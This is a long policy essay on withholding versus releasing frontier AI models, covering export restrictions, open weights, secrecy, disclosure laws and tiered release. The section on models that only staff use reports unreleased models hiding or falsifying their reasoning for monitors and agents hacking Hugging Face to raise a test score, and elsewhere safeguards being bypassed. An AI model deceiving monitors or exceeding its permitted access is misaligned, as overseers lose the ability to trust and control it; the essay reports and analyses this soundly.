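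In concessions reported by DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

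Anthropic had built a way to cut off access to its model, but the government could make the company use it within hours by sending a private letter. For four days in late June, a cabinet secretary in effect decided by name which organizations could use one of the world's strongest models. This supports the premise that withholding a model lets whoever controls access choose who else can use it, though that may not be the company that made the model.

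The models could be switched off only because they ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, while Fable 5 was switched off, and a letter from Lutnick could not have recalled them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats this loss of control as a reason not to publish the weights of frontier models. A user who lost Fable 5 could see it as a reason to publish them, since the power to shut off a dangerous model can also be used to shut off a harmless one.

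Some Europeans saw the episode as proof that Washington could cut them off at will. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have been a response, perhaps a disproportionate one, to a legitimate security concern, and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too, but European companies that depended on Fable 5 still lost it.

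### Courts, Congress and competitors

Congress played little part in ending the restriction. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access. They requested a reply by June 26, but Lutnick was already granting exemptions by then. The House hearing took place after both models had returned. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

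Courts did restrain the government in another dispute with Anthropic. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Three days earlier, Hegseth had also threatened to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

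On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government unlawfully retaliated against a critic and denied the company a fair process. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures earlier in the case, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

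The premise that existing checks do not bind the keeper is therefore too strong. A court can stop a government from punishing an AI company, at least if the company can afford to sue. But the final ruling took six months, which is about how far open-weight models trail closed ones by the longer estimates. If a keeper abused an exclusive capability, a court might not rule until others had the capability too.

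The dispute also shows how little a developer can do to restrain a government that has its model. Anthropic's two restrictions concern fighting and surveillance, where AI could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. But the court found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

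Competition did not help Anthropic hold its position either. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and OpenAI made a deal with it hours after the government punished Anthropic. When customers can switch to a rival, a company is less able to abuse its power over them, but a company acting alone also has trouble refusing a powerful customer. The public can object too, but only to decisions it hears about.

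### Whether open weights would spread the power

A company with the best model gets better answers than everyone else, and usually has more computers to run it on. Publishing the weights removes only its advantage in quality. Suppose a model's total useful output is about n × q, where n is the number of copies running and q is how much each copy accomplishes. A cloud company might run a million copies and a university a hundred. Once both have the same weights, q is equal, but the company's output is still 10,000 times the university's.

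The number of copies of a model that someone needs to run depends on the task. One copy may be enough for a journalist to check a ministry's figures or for a small company to look for flaws in its own program. Monitoring an entire population or running thousands of experiments to build the next model takes many copies. Open weights therefore help people protect themselves from powerful institutions more than they help people gain similar power.

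*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that openness does not by itself distribute power, because computing power, data and expertise remain unequal. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum about running models on one's own machine, cites earlier findings that open release rarely leads to shared profits or governance. But the forum's members valued being able to work offline, keep sensitive data at home and avoid updates that changed a model without warning. People whose work ran on downloaded models were unaffected on the evening of June 12.

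The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that open weights help new companies compete and give more people influence over how AI develops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that without open weights, communities in poorer regions might be shut out because they cannot afford to train their own models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. It notes that by August 2025, developers had published more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

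Those numbers are good evidence that open weights let many people adapt a model, but all 300,000 versions are based on models from two large companies. If Alibaba or Meta stops publishing, developers who build on its models can keep using the existing ones but won't get new ones. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concedes that perhaps only a few well-funded companies will be able to build frontier models, and that they may share them only for a time. Konwinski wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research effort to fill the gap, though he admits that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

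Wider release would spread some of the power. People could use a model independently, which would protect them from being cut off, but whoever owns the chips would keep the ability to build the next model or run millions of copies.

### Bostrom's trade-off

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about computing power in 2017, although he was writing mainly about publishing code and scientific ideas. He reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data. More of them can then build systems near the frontier, so one small group is less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. Influence would also follow existing wealth more closely, since anyone with money can buy chips and governments can control chips to some extent. Bostrom considered an open field less prone to capture than a closed one, where one laboratory might make a decisive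 discovery by luck.

He also saw how openness could have the opposite effect. In a closed field, each group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, which favors large organizations. If everyone shares ideas and only one insight is missing, a small group might supply it and take the lead, provided enough computing power is already available. Whether openness helps or hurts established powers therefore depends on whether hardware or ideas are scarcer.

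Bostrom argued that the drawback of openness is a closer race. A developer with a long lead can stop for six months to make a new system safe, or accept safeguards that slow the system down. If competitors are close behind, a leader that does either may lose its position to someone less careful. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten. Bostrom added that a world with many independent powers might fail to coordinate against a technology that favors attackers, such as cheap engineered microbes.

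Today's leads leave some room for caution, but not much. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model fits within a lead of a few months, but a six-month pause probably would not. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarizes later work in which Bostrom argues that the best plan may be to pause for weeks to months after a very advanced system exists and before anyone deploys it, because researchers learn most about safety early in that period. A four-month lead could cover such a pause, but not if openness cut the lead to one month. Nobody can make the leading developer use its lead for caution, though, and it could use those months to get further ahead.

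### What authoritarian governments would gain

Openness also gives power to governments that withhold it from their own citizens. AI Frontiers concedes that a company can deny users such as China's People's Liberation Army access to a closed model, but not to one whose weights it has published. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write in a Reuters report on the end of the June restriction that the US government worried about misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia.

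An American developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop an authoritarian government from using them. Such a government may already have large data centers and extensive records on its citizens, so the model may be the main thing it lacks. It could use the model to read messages and pick out opponents, work that would otherwise need thousands of willing officials. A dissident can run the same model on a laptop, without relying on a company that might report her to the police, but she can run only one copy while the government runs millions.

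The argument applies less well to China than to states without their own laboratories. Chinese companies already publish the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the closed frontier. If an American company published its best weights, China would gain those months, and other authoritarian governments would get models that much better than the Chinese ones they can already download. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that American export controls could keep such models from spreading. Open release therefore strengthens authoritarian states, but mostly by giving them sooner what they would soon have anyway. The few months matter most if a government could use them to make a military lead permanent, as Amodei fears.

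### Short protection and short power

The benefit and the danger of withholding a model both come from the developer's lead over outsiders. If outsiders lack a capability for five months, they cannot misuse it then, but they also cannot share in the power it brings. Critics who call withholding futile because rivals catch up within months therefore cannot also claim that it gives one company lasting control of that capability, and defenders who call the control harmless because it is brief have to admit that the protection is brief too.

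This symmetry is not perfect, partly because outsiders catch up at different times. OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview long before Z.ai published comparable weights. For much of those 20 weeks, Anthropic no longer had the only such model, but attackers who needed to run one themselves still could not get one. Protection can therefore outlast a monopoly if several companies reach a capability and all keep their weights private. The public still depends on those companies, but a customer turned away by one can try another.

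Over a series of models, the comparison becomes less favorable to withholding. A company that stays five or six months ahead always has capabilities its followers lack, even though it loses exclusive use of each model in turn. In hacking, by Lyptus Research's figures, it can keep handling tasks about twice as long as those its followers can handle. But withholding protects against a fixed danger, such as instructions for making a known virus, only until the first sufficiently capable model becomes public.

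A leader might also use a temporary advantage to make it permanent. The likeliest means is AI that does AI research. Let D be the lead, measured in months of progress. Suppose each month of lead speeds up the leader's research by a fraction k, because its models are better researchers, and speeds up the follower's by a fraction c, because there is more to copy. The lead then changes at the rate:

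dD/dt = (k − c)D

The lead shrinks if k is smaller than c and grows exponentially if k is larger. If the lead is four months, c is 0.10 and k is 0.02, the lead speeds up the leader's research by 8% but still halves in about nine months. If k is instead 0.15, the speedup is 60% and the lead doubles in about 14 months. These values are illustrative, but they show why a small change in how much AI contributes to research could turn a shrinking lead into a growing one. Exclusive access, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, is most dangerous if k stays above c for long enough that nobody can catch up.

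So far there is little sign that the lead is compounding. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lagged in general ability in early 2026 is only one month longer than its earlier estimate. A compounding lead should have grown much faster. Followers also have good models to use in their own research. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explains most of the progress at the frontier, which suggests that AI researchers would soon have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

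This evidence is weakest for the cases that would be most dangerous. It comes from released models, so it would miss a lead built on models that a company kept for itself. Mertens and colleagues' data also predate models that could do much research on their own. A temporary lead can bring in money for more chips, and a company that buys enough of them could stay ahead even after its rivals learn all its methods.

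Governments can also keep control through the authority to restrict models. Lutnick withdrew the June restriction after 18 days, but the department still claims the authority behind it. On the day he relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, another developer released its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, as Mayer Brown reports. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process. Officials with this power can keep control even after rivals catch up with the leading company, because they can apply it to whichever closed American model is strongest at the time.

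## Secret from the public but not from rivals

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its users knew within hours and could complain, which people cannot do about a model they have never heard of. A developer can guard a model's weights without hiding what the model can do. Anthropic did this in April, when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale but published a long report on it. A developer can also hide the model's abilities, or what its own staff do with them, but the security case for this is weaker because criminals cannot use test scores to attack anyone. The scores can guide a rival laboratory, but they also help people judge whether the developer is acting safely.

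### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically have a new frontier capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expected a company that built AGI to stay silent for longer while using it to build stronger systems, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

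His guess roughly fits the few cases with known dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, and announced o1 about ten months after Reuters first reported on the project. But companies sometimes announce a capability long before they sell it, so how long they keep it secret is largely their choice. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI revealed that a model had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, though it did not plan to release the model for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

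Kokotajlo worried most about who would judge whether a secret system was safe. He expected only a few dozen people to be assigned to find out whether it could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak the secret. He also expected the company to tell the president early. A president who was already keeping the secret would regard a whistleblower as a traitor, while one who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down.

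Having only a small group of reviewers is a particular problem if a system tries to hide its own faults, which Kokotajlo thought likely to happen at least a few times in hurried development. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing a hidden flaw. With 36 reviewers, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. With 360, it is about 97%. Colleagues who share tools, assumptions and an employer tend to miss the same things, so adding outsiders should help more than adding staff. For the same reason that more reviewers are more likely to find a flaw, a leak becomes more likely as more people get access. This is a strong objection to handing out weights, but a much weaker one to publishing test results.

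Kokotajlo once thought, much like Bostrom, that openness would make the race between developers more dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and that the Chinese government would learn of an American project through spying anyway. He had also assumed that the way to stop bad people from using AGI to seize power was for good people to build it first, but he came to think that even good people would be tempted to abuse it. He still wanted to keep the weights from terrorists, but he wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do and scientists to be able to criticize the case for their safety.

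His claim about rivals is the most doubtful part of his argument. Even a laboratory already working as hard as it can must choose what to work on, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 seems to have helped DeepSeek choose. One commenter on the essay made this point, adding that published results would also help competitors raise money. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already. On that view, secrecy leaves few rivals uninformed but lets everyone else dismiss the news as hype.

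The main objection in the comments is that publicity would only move power from one small group to another. The argument is that somebody has to choose the goals of a superhuman system, and whoever does controls the future. If the company's leaders keep the secret, they choose the goals. If they tell the president, he can take over the project. If they tell everyone and try to organize a democratic decision, the government may subvert the process, and nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people into one set of goals.

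This objection doesn't affect the argument about safety, because a president who took over the project would still benefit from thousands of outsiders looking for its flaws. Publicity can also limit power when the public doesn't make the final decision, contrary to what the objection assumes, because a court or legislature that knows what an official is doing can restrain him without making the decision itself. The objection is stronger if the system is so capable that its owner can ignore courts. An announcement at that point would come too late to help, which is a reason to disclose earlier.

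### What Congress and Stalin knew

Kokotajlo supports his argument with the example of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. He says the project hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

He is mostly right about Congress. The army paid for the project out of presidential emergency funds and vaguely worded items in its own budget, and members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman got a full briefing only on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

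But a dozen of the 531 members of Congress had some official knowledge of the bomb program, which cost about $2 billion. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), describes how the cost became too large to hide. In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues told three leaders of the House about the bomb, and in June they told four senators. These seven helped get the money approved without public debate. Five more congressmen toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge in May 1945.

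Soviet intelligence knew more, and knew it earlier. In autumn 1941 its agents in London reported that British scientists thought a uranium bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British project, began passing secrets to Moscow that year and moved to the American laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who joined Los Alamos at 18, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information. When Truman mentioned to Stalin in July that the United States had a weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little surprise.

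The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American one, on August 29, 1949, a little over 49 months after the American test. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates one to two years. That is plausible, because Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951. If Holloway is right, spies cut the American lead from between 61 and 73 months to 49, a reduction of a fifth to a third. Holloway also describes how the Soviet program was held back by a shortage of uranium, which stolen documents could not supply.

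The project's secrecy worked better against the countries it was first aimed at. Captured German physicists, whom British officers were secretly recording, were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. GCHQ's early work on public-key cryptography also apparently never leaked. So a government can hide a project from its rivals as well as from its citizens. But secrecy failed at Los Alamos because several people inside sympathized with the Soviet Union, and a company cannot easily be sure that none of its staff sympathize with a rival or take money from one.

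The nuclear comparison is imperfect, partly because spying could save a rival much more time and work in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, the country still needed reactors, factories and four more years to build a bomb. A spy who copies a model's weights has stolen a finished product, which a government with enough chips could run within days. This is a good reason to guard the weights, but it does not justify hiding what the model can do.

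An atomic bomb also did nothing until somebody decided to use it, whereas a company's staff may use an unreleased model all day. The worst fear of some physicists at Los Alamos was that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations based on known physical laws showed that it would not. No comparable theory predicts what goals a model will have after training, so AI researchers need outside criticism more than the physicists did.

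An elected president approved the Manhattan Project in wartime, whereas a private company can decide by itself to train a model in secret. But the company may find the secret harder to keep, because it has investors to impress and its staff are free to join competitors.

### Kantrowitz on error and corruption

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy is dangerous for everyone, whereas the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that, in the long run, secrecy weakens the side that practices it. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions".

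Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors from cherished ones, which powerful people want to keep because their prestige, money or political position depends on them. In open science, opponents attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals. In a secret project, they cannot appeal to outsiders, so the dispute becomes an internal political fight, which the more powerful side wins whether or not it is right. Secrecy also protects waste and corruption, since officials do not have to justify their decisions to anyone who might object.

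Kantrowitz thought these problems grew with time. He thought the Manhattan Project could succeed in secret because its scientists brought their habits from open universities and because the war discouraged self-interest. A country that had kept such an institution secret for decades would, he thought, do worse. His best evidence was an argument from an opponent, Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who had objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumed a handful of mathematicians working in the open could find things that foreign governments had missed in secret. If so, they could presumably find things the NSA had missed too.

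Kantrowitz gave few other examples, and some organizations seem to be counterexamples. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and learned that the NSA already knew about it. Academics did not publish the method until around 1990. After more than twenty years of secrecy, the NSA was still far ahead of open science. This doesn't show that secrecy did the NSA no harm, because nobody knows how good an open NSA would have been, but it counts against the idea that secret institutions inevitably decay. Kantrowitz's argument also establishes only that secrecy does some harm, which somebody still has to weigh against what an enemy would gain from the information.

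Private companies routinely develop products in secret, and many do it well, which also seems to contradict Kantrowitz's argument. But their secrecy usually ends when they start selling the product, because customers then find its faults and competitors point them out. A company that uses a model for years without selling it avoids that scrutiny, so the argument applies better to it than to an ordinary business.

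### Models that only the staff use

Every frontier model spends some time in internal deployment. Developers use much of that time for useful safety testing, but they also have commercial reasons to prolong it. AI Frontiers suggests that a developer has little reason to sell a competitor the tool that speeds up its own research, and mentions a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and reserved for its engineers.

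Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 10 expected companies to keep such models to themselves, 4 expected public release, and 6 gave mixed answers. Researchers cited competitive advantage as a reason for keeping them in 12 interviews, a shortage of computing power in 10, and preventing the spread of capabilities in only 6. In 10 interviews, however, researchers thought companies needed the revenue too badly to hold a model back.

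The sample is small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. But if the participants are right about the motives, a company may keep a model in-house for profit and describe the decision as a security measure. Outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was behind the decision, because the same model may be both dangerous to release and valuable to keep.

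By late 2026, safety was another reason some employees wanted their companies to keep models in-house. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and that researchers had struggled to contain them in tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, or to stop training new ones.

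These sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But public evidence supports at least part of their account. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The companies evidently have models well beyond what they sell, and the public heard about this one because Anthropic chose to present the result.

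"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The summer's accidents support that statement. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mills, so they harmed a company that could not use them. The AI agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

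Withholding a model from the public was designed to stop outsiders from misusing it. It does not prevent harm that the model causes while the developer's own staff use or test it. It may even make such harm more likely if a company that has given up on selling a model uses it more intensively for research and shows it to fewer outsiders. The employees who oppose release could therefore bring about the situation that worries Kokotajlo, unless their companies also limit their own use of the models.

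Anthropic has done some of both. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei explained that the company's filters for detecting misuse were not good enough for stronger models, and wrote that it had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. He also announced a separate six-week delay on November 30. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), that delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the next model.

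The release pause protects the public from criminals who would misuse a new model. Only the internal limits and the pretraining delay address what a model might do inside the company. All of these measures are voluntary, and Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough. The pause also extends the time during which only Anthropic's staff have the newest models.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

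Most of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic's model reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. California and the European Union have taken some of that choice away from companies.

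California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its strictest rules apply when the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million. The European rules come from the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can comply with the act's safety requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

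| Information | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages risk, including from models in internal use | Public, with redactions allowed | Full text to the EU's AI Office, summary to the public |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | The AI Office sees when the company plans to run interim tests |
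| Report on a particular model | Public, once outsiders can use the model | To the AI Office before the model goes on the market, summary to the public |
| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | To the AI Office, within two to five days for some of the worst kinds |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with Europe's disclosures to regulators. That contrast applies to models on sale but nearly disappears for unreleased ones. California's SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to third parties for use, excluding access for outside testers. A company can therefore use a model internally for years without publishing a report on it.

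The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of any assessments the company makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act exempts these summaries from California's public records law and limits access to staff who need to know. It explicitly lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but has no matching provision for the summaries. This resembles the arrangement of 1944, when a few officials learned of the project and most legislators did not. The restriction is defensible because a summary might describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit. But a few readers at a disaster agency cannot replace the many critics whom Kokotajlo and Kantrowitz had in mind.

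The state also does not tell companies how to make the assessments. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the strictest rules.

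The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company would not have to tell California if spies quietly copied its frontier model. An accident like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count either, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The European rules are stricter on this point. The law firm BCLP lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

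Outsiders cannot be sure which companies California's rules cover, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the definition of a large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies are probably known to meet it now.

The European code covers more of the period before release. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to consider models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell, and to run lighter tests throughout development. Each company gives the AI Office its unredacted risk framework within five business days of adopting it. In it, the company has to estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. This is the sort of early warning Kokotajlo wanted, although it goes to officials in Brussels,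 not the public. But the code's firm deadline for a full risk assessment is the date a model goes on the market, so a model the company never intends to sell may get its full assessment late or not at all.

If a company tells regulators too little, its employees may be the only people who can supply the missing information. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. The law protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, which would exclude many of the engineers who train and use the models. It also does not protect people who take their concerns to a journalist, as Mills's sources did.

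## Arrangements between full secrecy and full release

A developer can share a model with people it trusts, or tell the public what the model can do, without publishing the weights. It can also wait before publishing the weights, or publish them only if the model passes certain tests. Companies have tried some version of each arrangement. In nearly every case the developer has decided alone, which is critics' main objection to withholding.

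### Access for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Only vetted organizations can use Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example. Both companies keep the weights secret even from the organizations they approve. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it similarly let vetted customers working on biodefense and the life sciences apply for a less restricted version.

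*Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) describes a fallback that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July. If a request triggers the model's security controls, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so an unverified programmer may get a weaker answer rather than none.

The main achievement of verified access so far is that Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws. Verified access also makes misuse much harder for terrorists, who have to deceive the developer or steal an approved user's access. A few hobbyists reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, but a developer can end such access once it notices. A state can also set up a convincing company or try to steal the weights. Verification therefore hinders weak governments more than strong ones.

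The developer has to watch its customers to notice misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company admits that this policy has "real costs for us with customers".

Verification also turns away honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and the developer judges 95% of each group correctly. It will refuse nine or ten of the attackers and about 5,000 honest applicants. A stricter check would catch any remaining attacker only by refusing more people whose employers or documents the developer does not recognize. Verified access lets more people use a model, but the developer keeps control of it, because the developer decides who counts as legitimate and refused applicants have no independent body to appeal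 to.

### A delay before the weights come out

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first and only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. Z.ai also promised to audit some open-source projects, arguing that small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed-model companies. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

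The delay did little to strengthen the safeguards. After the release, Anthropic's researchers bypassed them in most simulated tests. Z.ai's promise to verify users was also weaker than it sounded, because the company can check the identities of people who use its own service but not of those who run the downloaded weights on other machines.

So the delay was useful mainly as time for repairs, and two weeks is not much. Suppose developers repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. The share they have repaired after t days is:

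1 − 2^(−t/60)

That comes to 15% after two weeks and 80% after twenty. Glasswing's first partners had been searching for more than four months when Z.ai made its announcement, so the extra two weeks added little for them. The extra time mattered more to defenders who had never had access to a model this good.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, but his objection still applies after a short delay, because once the weights are public, terrorists and foreign governments can have them too. Z.ai could have canceled the release if its tests had gone badly, but only before it published the weights. In return, nobody can cut off people who downloaded GLM-5.3, and no other arrangement takes as much control away from the developer.

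### Openness that depends on test results

A fixed delay ends whether or not the model is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes instead that a model should be only as open as its tests justify. The proposal responds to a lack of common standards. In 2025, for example, Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and did not release the weights. DeepSeek, which did not have to pass Anthropic's tests, published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, though those benchmarks did not measure the same risks as Anthropic's tests.

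Özcan and colleagues propose letting anyone download a model whose risks fall below an agreed threshold. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as medical databases do with patient records. It could also offer a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers use the model without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

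They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. No country has adopted the whole scheme, but OpenAI applied part of it to its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. It postponed the release for more safety tests, and its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI published the weights in August after even this version stayed below the company's "High" risk level. Testing a retrained version makes sense because attackers will retrain the model too, though they may later find better methods than the testers had.

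Agreeing on a threshold would be difficult. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the National Academies of Sciences and one by RAND. Both organizations concluded that making a weapon with the AI of the time still took considerable expertise. But the National Academies studied specialized design tools and saw reason for continued monitoring, while RAND studied general-purpose models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. An official could have justified either publication or a ban, depending on which report they used.

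The weakest part of the proposal is its plan to let researchers download dangerous models. Meta let researchers download LLaMA, and its weights soon leaked. A foreign intelligence service would also find it easier to steal a model from one of a hundred universities than from its developer. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but they may be too restrictive for researchers who want to examine a model's internals. Özcan and colleagues also discuss training methods that would erase dangerous knowledge or make safeguards hard to remove, but they describe these methods as early-stage.

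Tiered release would give moderate protection against terrorists if the tests were good and every developer had to use them. Control would be shared, since the public would get the safer models while officials and developers decided what to do with the others. A wrong test result could be corrected later only if the model had been withheld, because nobody could take back a published model.

### Publishing the evidence but not the weights

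In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo proposes keeping the weights secret while publishing nearly everything the public needs to judge the company. Chief executives would first promise not to build AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached a set score on agreed tests, the company would publish its internal models' best results on every capability that matters. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its models do not endanger people, and invite comments. Employees could criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission.

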